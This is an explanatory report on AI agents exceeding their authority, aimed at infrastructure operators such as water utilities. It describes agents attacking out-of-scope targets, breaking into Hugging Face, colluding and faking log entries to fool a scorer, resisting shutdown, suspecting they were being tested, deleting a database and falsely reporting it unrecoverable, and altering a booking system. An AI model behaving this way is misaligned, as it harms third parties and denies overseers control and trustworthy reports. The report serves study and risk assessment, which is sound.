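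### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI next tried to study this kind of behaviour in a simulation instead of on the live internet, again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

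This time the researchers also tested whether unclear instructions were the cause by rewriting the prompt to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions cannot explain every case.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The fault arguably lies as much in the reply as in the model, and a water utility could easily repeat it, for instance by using an approval system that answers "proceed if safe" whenever the operator is busy.

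According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed that the targets were not real and behaved differently as a result. Many of the attacks might also have failed with the usual filters on. The 29.2 percent figure measures what the model tried to do with those filters removed, so it is a poor estimate of how often a customer would see an attack.

These results concern whether models tend to overstep their instructions. AISI separately measures what models are capable of by telling them to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Nobody was defending the network at the time, and a configuration error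 gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show whether they would disobey, but it is relevant to how much damage a disobedient model could do.

### Models in charge of weapons and grids

None of these experiments involved physical equipment such as a valve or a circuit breaker. Some researchers have put models in charge of systems where a bad decision would kill people or cut off a service, but they have mostly tested the models' judgement rather than whether they overstep their instructions.

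In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which reports on 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. The rules gave the models authority to launch, so the launches did not overstep their instructions. A game about nuclear crisis also invites escalation, and losing it has no real consequences. Still, the games suggest that an obedient model can be a poor choice for a role with irreversible options.

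Experiments on electricity grids have a longer history. RTE, which operates France's high-voltage network, has organised competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*, in which entrants submit software agents to keep a simulated grid running. The agents can switch lines, rearrange connections and adjust generation, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. In one track of the 2020 contest, an automated opponent also disconnected lines. Even the best agents failed to prevent blackouts in some of the simulated periods.

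Many of these agents learned by trial and error from a numerical score. They had no written instructions to overstep and could issue only grid commands, so their blackouts were failures of reliability. A simulated network is also simpler than a national one.

### Reliability

Test results should distinguish a model that fails at its assigned task from one that decides to do something else, because the two need different safeguards. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It also found that leading systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The half-hour figure is certainly out of date, but the uneven ability matters more to a plant, where an agent may optimise a week of pumping correctly and then mishandle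 one stuck sensor.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe an early version of Mythos Preview that was asked to end one evaluation job and shut down others as well. The event is hard to classify, because the model may have misunderstood the request or been careless about the request's limits. They class it as a goal that generalised wrongly and point out that such failures do not require a coherent hidden goal. If an agent at the water works is told to isolate one pump and isolates four, the emergency is the same whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters afterwards, because better instructions may correct a misunderstanding but will help less if the model understood the original ones.

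### When the instructions conflict

Ambiguity had already caused a dispute over earlier tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown to complete the problems. In some runs it did this even when told to allow the shutdown.

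Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that o3 had received two conflicting orders, one to finish the problems and one to permit the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. In their view, o3 had resisted because it was trying to work out what the user wanted most, not because it wished to survive.

Palisade then tested more models with clearer wording. Some still interfered, in up to 97 percent of runs. The rate depended on how strongly the instruction was emphasized and where it appeared in the prompt. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an integrator writes, than when it was in the user's message.

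Neither side's result removes the hazard. Real instructions often conflict, and an agent told to "keep the reservoir above 60 percent" and "stop when the operator says so" will eventually have to choose between them. The reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda gives the integrator an easy precaution, which is to write down which instruction takes priority, but Palisade's later tests suggest that this may not be enough.

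### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was higher in tests of shutdown resistance and high autonomy, which matter most for loss of control.

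The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test, so researchers can't assume their results are a lower limit on misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it suspected a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs in the research scenario, and sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12, compared with four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that suspicion improved Gemini's behaviour. A model may also treat a suspected test as a game without real consequences.

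It is hard to count how often models suspect they are being tested, because they do not always write it down. The clues that make them suspicious are also hard to remove. AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment from which researchers had tried to remove identifying information, but the agent still named the institute and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Models can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic has described four incidents in which an outside partner running a test told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Those incidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July, happened during evaluations, where a model has some reason to think its targets are fictional. An agent working at a plant might reason the same way if its instructions or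 training had led it to expect exercises.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* treats evaluation awareness as a research priority because it is now a major obstacle to safety testing. OpenAI also acknowledged the limits of testing when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A plant engineer may find it easier than an AI company does to make a test look real to an agent. Recorded sensor data replayed through the agent's ordinary interface looks just like live data until the agent acts and the readings don't change in response. A good process simulator can keep the test realistic for longer.

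### Lessons from a chimp

The most thorough critique of this research came from within AISI. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and wanted to find language, and they read too much into striking anecdotes. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that much of the signing followed prompts from the teachers.

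Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming. They say researchers describe models in human terms without justification, rely on anecdotes, often run no control condition, and lack a clear theory of what scheming would be. For example, to tell whether the threat of being replaced affects a model's decision to blackmail its boss, researchers need to test the same model without that threat.

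The later experiments address part of the critique, which does not show that models are safe. AISI's simulation compared three models and two versions of the instructions, and Lynch and colleagues counted every run and reported suspicion separately. The complaint about theory still applies. Researchers can now say with some confidence that certain models sometimes attack targets outside their instructions, but they disagree about whether to call this scheming, persistence or role-play.

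The answer matters to a plant engineer mainly when she wants to predict what the agent will do in an untested situation.

### One model, four rates

The experiments are weakest at predictions of that kind. GPT-5.6 Sol has been through enough of them to allow a comparison. Besides the two AISI tests above, it was tested in a study of cheating reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted any attempt to reach a goal through an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as cheating, and found that every model it tested cheated at least some of the time. The models often failed to admit it afterwards. OpenAI has also run its own test of whether models stay within an authorised target, and the security company Socket quotes the results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

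| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target test | going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| AISI's cheating study | attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| AISI's simulation | completing an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| AISI's live-internet runs | unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 run in 35 (about 3%) | Claude Mythos 5: 9 runs in 43 (about 21%) |

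Some of the spread in results is unsurprising, because an attempt to cheat is a smaller step than a completed attack. It is harder to explain why the tests rank the models differently. Astra looks perfect compared with Sol in OpenAI's test but much worse than Sol in AISI's simulation. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls in realistic office work. These results can all be correct, since Astra may be better behaved in most settings and more persistent in a few. In that case, a buyer who saw only one of the tests would choose the wrong model for some jobs.

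If the same model's rate can differ sixteenfold between cybersecurity tests, the engineer cannot use a published figure to predict how often an agent will silence a low-pressure alarm. The experiments do give her reason to test for it. She would need to use the exact model, instructions and list of commands she intends to install, with an operator who is sometimes slow to answer, and repeat the test when the developer replaces the model.

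## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Other developers then searched their own records and found smaller breaches. People who use AI agents for ordinary work have also reported that agents deleted databases and altered bookings. Incidents like these have real victims, unlike most experiments, but it is often hard to know how many similar agents caused no trouble.

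### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack one program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

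METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Agents stuck with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

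OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

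METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although early accounts, such as one in The Decoder, said they were trying to steal solutions to the test. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face to find records of other test runs that might show them how to get past this check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

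The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing because the results would help the group. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 percent joined the attack. METR found that those that joined recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the shared effort and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

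About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Whenever the agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the scorer, not a person. This is only slightly reassuring, because a faked log entry will also mislead a human who reads it.

METR's findings depend heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. The investigators spent six days on the premises and could not run the research model themselves. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could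 not rule out that it had. The basic sequence of events is fairly reliable, since OpenAI's own investigation gives much the same account, but the percentages and the descriptions of motive are less reliable.

### Missed warnings and a late stop

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour back to May, when an agent needed a data file it could not access and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

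| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | One team noticed the notes and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used |
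| 7–8 July | Found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The repair in early July failed because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another. The company therefore closed a security hole without addressing the behaviour that had led agents to find it, and the agents found another in about a day.

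Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and announced the breach three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began investigating after an alert about its own infrastructure, and connected the alert to the Hugging Face breach only when responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

The agents' influence continued after the test ended. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had already found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. A water utility that revoked an agent's login would have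 the same problem if the agent had created a second account or scheduled pump commands for the following week.

### Lost control or negligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats the breach as an early case of lost control. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* quotes him describing the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

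Others blame the people who ran the test. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says in Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the isolation was extremely lax. In his view, the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the breach negligence, not the work of a super-capable AI going rogue. In Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he dismisses catastrophic scenarios in general as science fiction, and he thinks they help AI companies recruit.

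There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was negligent. It had given many tests the same login to the package service. Its staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue, and it restarted testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the service. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the risk each time an agent gained a new ability.

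Misra's claim about training is only partly right. OpenAI trained the research model for persistence and teamwork, and the unauthorised message board was running during some of that training, so the agents may have learned to use the board then. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to break in, and they knew they were acting outside their task, so the break-in was a failure of alignment as well as isolation. OpenAI draws lessons about both security and alignment in its report.

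Negligence and loss of control can both explain the breach. Misra and Guerrero-Saade explain why OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, and Amodei is alarmed that it failed. Nobody at OpenAI was constraining the agents from 8 July, when they reached the internet again, until 20 July. That meets the definition of loss of control, even though a better-run company might have avoided it. The known damage would still put the breach among the mildest cases on Apollo Research's scale, and there is no sign that the agents resisted when OpenAI tried to shut them down.

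If negligent isolation allowed the breach, it is weak evidence that agents, including future models, can escape from good isolation. But it is not conclusive evidence that good isolation would hold, because the agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in the package service, which routine patching would not have fixed. Keeping the agents off a shared service altogether might have prevented the breach.

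Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored what it could do. Even cautious exploration can cause harm in a critical system, for example by closing the wrong valve at a pumping station.

Experts also disagree about whether people could always shut an agent down. In the same Associated Press article, carried by Business Standard, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, said an agent might rent or hack outside computers and run itself there, beyond its developer's reach. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied that current advanced models need huge data centres and that few places in the world could host them. The July agents ran code on outside machines,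 but OpenAI stopped them by ending its own tests.

Attributing the breach to negligence gives water utilities little reassurance. OpenAI employs security specialists and knew it was testing models for their ability to hack. Most utilities have fewer specialists and would expect the agent to run pumps. The breach also harmed a third party. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares it to an industrial accident that affected a company that had no contract with the one responsible.

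### Breaches at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

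Unlike the OpenAI agents, which knew that they had left their test, the Claude models had been told that everything around them was simulated. A person who fires a gun after being assured that it holds blanks is less culpable than one who knows it is loaded, though the harm to the victim is the same. Better training might have restrained the OpenAI agents, but the main safeguard needed in the Claude cases was a check that the test was disconnected from the internet.

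Detection was slow here too. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents. It had identified all three by the next day, so the evidence was not hard to find once somebody looked. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model found ways round another company's security. An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. None of the other cases came as close to a public service. Opening a file does not stop anyone's treatment, but the agent crossed a boundary that a government body had set, and an agent with permission to edit records could do more harm by the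 same kind of mistake.

### Cases from everyday use

Most of these breaches happened in tests that gave agents hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off. A utility is more likely to face the kind of trouble people have had with agents doing ordinary jobs.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent made by the company Replit. He had told it to stop making changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit apologised and separated customers' live databases from the copies used for development. This was a sound response, because the original setup had relied on a written instruction to protect data that the agent could delete. The false report is just as relevant to a plant, because an operator who trusted a similar one during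 an emergency might not try a recovery that would have worked.

The cause of an interruption at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an internal AI coding tool, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let the tool make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The interruption affected a service that customers in part of China used to track their costs. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence.

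Amazon may be right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption, but the tool still matters because it chose the drastic step. The disagreement matters less for a plant engineer than for Amazon's reputation, because in either case someone should have restricted the permissions before the tool used them.

In a smaller incident in Australia, a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, published an alert the day after the story broke. ASD (2026) describes the behaviour as a shortcut that achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It advises individuals to use agents only for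 low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

With the waiting list, the assistant served its user at the expense of a stranger who had not agreed to deal with it. An agent that a factory uses to secure its water supply might treat a utility's online booking system the same way. ASD therefore also advises organisations to look for weaknesses in the services they offer, since other people's agents may find them first.

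### How often agents overstep

Estimating how often AI agents exceed their authority requires counting both the incidents and the occasions when an agent could have exceeded its authority but did not.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were part of three break-ins. The AI Security Institute's live-internet tests produced unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic was looking for break-ins across many kinds of run, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action in one difficult exercise where every agent had internet access. Neither figure measures how often a commercial product fails.

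The best data on ordinary use come from *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The paper examined nearly a million actions taken by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in supervising 73 percent of these actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the company could not see what happened on the other organisations' side. "Involved" might therefore mean anything from careful review to clicking "approve" without reading.

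The 0.8 percent figure for irreversible actions is reassuring about current use, but much less so about use in a plant. About half of the activity was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. At that rate, an agent that sent one command a minute would still take 11 or 12 irreversible actions a day. The share could be far higher at a water works, since nobody can recall chlorine already in the pipes. The study also measured how much authority people give agents, not how often agents exceed it.

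Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it work without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. This might be a sensible change from approving every step to watching for trouble, but watching works only if trouble develops slowly enough for the user to notice, which a plant engineer cannot assume.

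A 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used posts on the social network X to collect nearly 700 cases in which AI systems appeared to deceive users or act against their instructions. The monthly number rose about fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Nobody knows how many uses these cases came from. The increase could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents, longer tasks or more willingness to post about mishaps. Posts also rarely include the user's full instructions, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the agent disobeyed or the user was unclear.

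Missing cases also distort the count. Companies do not have to publish most incidents, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that even California's law on advanced AI did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Victims may not know about an incident, as with two of the three organisations that Claude models entered. On the other hand, a striking story about a disobedient agent attracts far more attention than thousands of uneventful runs. These errors have opposite effects, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

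Better records would make the risk easier to assess. On 16 October 2026 three United States agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises the definition as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. It argues for shared reports of near misses that record what the agent was supposed to do, which boundary it crossed and how people contained it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but a utility could keep the same records. If it also logged the number of commands its agent sent, it could calculate how often incidents occur per command, which public collections can't show because they lack that total.

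Engineers can still learn from these cases without knowing how often such incidents occur. Several of the agents described here exceeded their authority after they could not complete a task by permitted means. The OpenAI agents had impossible targets in July and missing files in May, and an error in the AI Security Institute's prompt sometimes had the same effect. An agent controlling pumps would be in a similar position if a main burst and it could no longer maintain its target pressure. This suggests testing the agent on impossible targets and giving it a way to report failure without lowering its score.

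### Outages of physical infrastructure

As of late 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an AI agent causing an outage of physical infrastructure on its own initiative. The AWS interruption affected a software service, and Hugging Face does not operate power or water systems.

After disruptions in November 2026 at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Microsoft, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed "superintelligence" could be responsible. Mullin himself described the incidents as unrelated. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations: the installation of a router at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Some senators have demanded a fuller account of the FAA's failure,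 which stopped flights from taking off. An independent investigation would be worthwhile, but an unexplained detail in a router installation is not evidence that an AI agent was involved.

People have also used AI agents to attack critical systems, but because those agents were working for the attackers, the incidents provide little evidence of whether agents exceed their authority. In January 2026 attackers used Claude to find monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility but failed to breach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. In July other attackers used a set of AI agents to break into at least seven energy companies and steal data, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). These incidents do show that AI agents can reach the office networks of organisations that run critical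 systems.

Older methods of attack still work too. CBINEWS found no evidence that attackers had used AI in a series of intrusions at small American water systems in 2026. Many of these systems had left controllers exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) draws a comparison from Germany, where researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the wiki to communicate. Shortly before this was reported, human saboteurs had attacked the country's electricity supply by much cruder means. A utility with a limited budget should probably change its default passwords before it prepares for attacks by groups of AI agents.

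The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Few utilities have yet given an AI agent direct authority over physical equipment, so agents have had few opportunities to cause an incident there. Causes are also easy to misclassify. An outage caused by an agent's change can be labelled a "software bug" or "user error", as the argument over Kiro showed. Investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent was responsible unless the plant's logs record which commands came from the agent, which came from a person and who approved them.

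## How automation has fared in power, aviation, finance and other critical systems

Most evidence of how software performs when it controls critical systems comes from programs older and simpler than AI agents. For decades, these programs have adjusted aircraft controls, routed share orders and disconnected faulty power lines, usually without trouble. Official inquiries into the worst failures reconstructed events almost minute by minute, in more detail than AI developers usually publish about their own incidents.

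### Where AI sits in a plant today

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and allied agencies, uses the model to sort examples of AI. The last column of the table below adds an equivalent at the water works.

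| Level | Equipment | Example uses of AI | At the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models | Chlorine sensor, valve motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | Controller that keeps a pump at its set speed |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators | Operator's screen for one pumping station |
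| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators | Archive of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, threat detection across plant and office data | Billing, maintenance planning |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. In most of these examples, AI advises or warns a person. Models clearly help to run equipment only at level 1, and those models are small and trained in advance. A utility that let a language-model agent set pump speeds would be using the technology well below the levels where it is typically used. The table mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how many plants have already done this.

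An AI that only gives advice can still affect physical equipment. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI assistant for grid operators that reads manuals and incident tickets but has no authority over switches. An attacker corrupts one of its sources, and it recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure, so in practice the assistant's advice determines the switch's position. An honest error in a manual could have the same result.

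The Carnegie Endowment's December 2026 study of American infrastructure is more worrying than the agencies' table. Pendleton and colleagues write that infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations, and they compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. They also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. If a utility's AI runs in a distant data centre, a power cut could disable the AI just when the utility needs it to restore supply.

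Most public examples from the power sector are closer to the agencies' table. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation near its lines. The state's regulator does not know the full extent of utilities' AI use, and in September 2026 it gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, citing a "growing dependency".

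Adoption figures do not measure how much authority AI has. In *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs a security company, says that around 81 percent of North American utilities use AI-related technologies, and that over 1,600 medical devices with AI in them have authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator. The first figure would count a utility that uses AI to forecast demand the same as one that lets AI open breakers. Similarly, a device that highlights a shadow on a scan for a radiologist has much less authority than one that adjusts a drug dose.

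Transport already has AI with far more authority. *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes Waymo's cars carrying passengers in Atlanta with nobody in the driver's seat. The car's software decides when to brake, and no person could approve each decision in time. But its range of actions is narrow. It can steer, accelerate and brake, and driving doesn't require it to create an account on somebody else's computer.

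### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's use of AI to control cooling in its data centres is one of the best-documented successes of AI in running industrial equipment. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers interact in ways that are hard to capture in fixed rules, and the best settings change with the weather and the computing load. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that recommendations from neural networks trained on past sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling at one site by up to 40 percent. Operators still had to check and carry out each recommendation, which they found laborious.

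In 2018 Google announced that it had let the system act directly. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded combinations that broke safety constraints or whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and chose the best of those left. The data centre's control system checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI broke a constraint or lost its connection, the plant returned gradually to conventional rules, to avoid a sudden change to the equipment. Operators could also switch off AI control at any time.

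Google reported that savings rose from 12 percent when direct control began to about 30 percent nine months later, as the system gathered data. Google had kept the AI within narrower limits than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. The company calculated these figures itself, comparing the plant with its own earlier performance rather than with a similar plant running without AI at the same time.

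Jim Gao, who had led Google's work, later co-founded Phaidra to sell AI control to industrial plants. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and Google reported live experiments with the building-equipment company Trane in two commercial facilities, where a learning controller cut energy use by about 9 and 13 percent. No serious failure of Google's system has become public. Companies seldom publish minor failures, but overheated servers would have been hard to hide from customers for long.

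Google's system controlled machinery directly, so its success is relevant to the water works, but it could only set a fixed group of numbers. It could request colder water, but it could not write a program, contact another agent or change the limits that the local controls enforced. Falling back on conventional rules was also easy, because people had cooled data centres that way for years and a few minutes of inefficient cooling did little harm.

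### Repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted during manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It didn't need the pilots' approval, and it could act again after they had corrected it. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

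The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, traced the accident to a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). Engineers had fitted it the day before the accident. On the first flight with the new sensor, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew turned two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely and reported several faults, but did not mention the switches or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight. The airline sent the aircraft out the next morning on the flight that crashed.

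On flight 610 the control column began to shake at lift-off, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps a second time, the flight recorder logged 26 automatic nose-down commands in about six and a half minutes. The crew countered the first 21 with the trim switches on the columns, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. The captain then asked the first officer to take over but didn't tell him how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer made shorter corrections. Within a minute, the stabiliser had moved from 5.4 units to 0.3 (lower numbers mean more nose-down). He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

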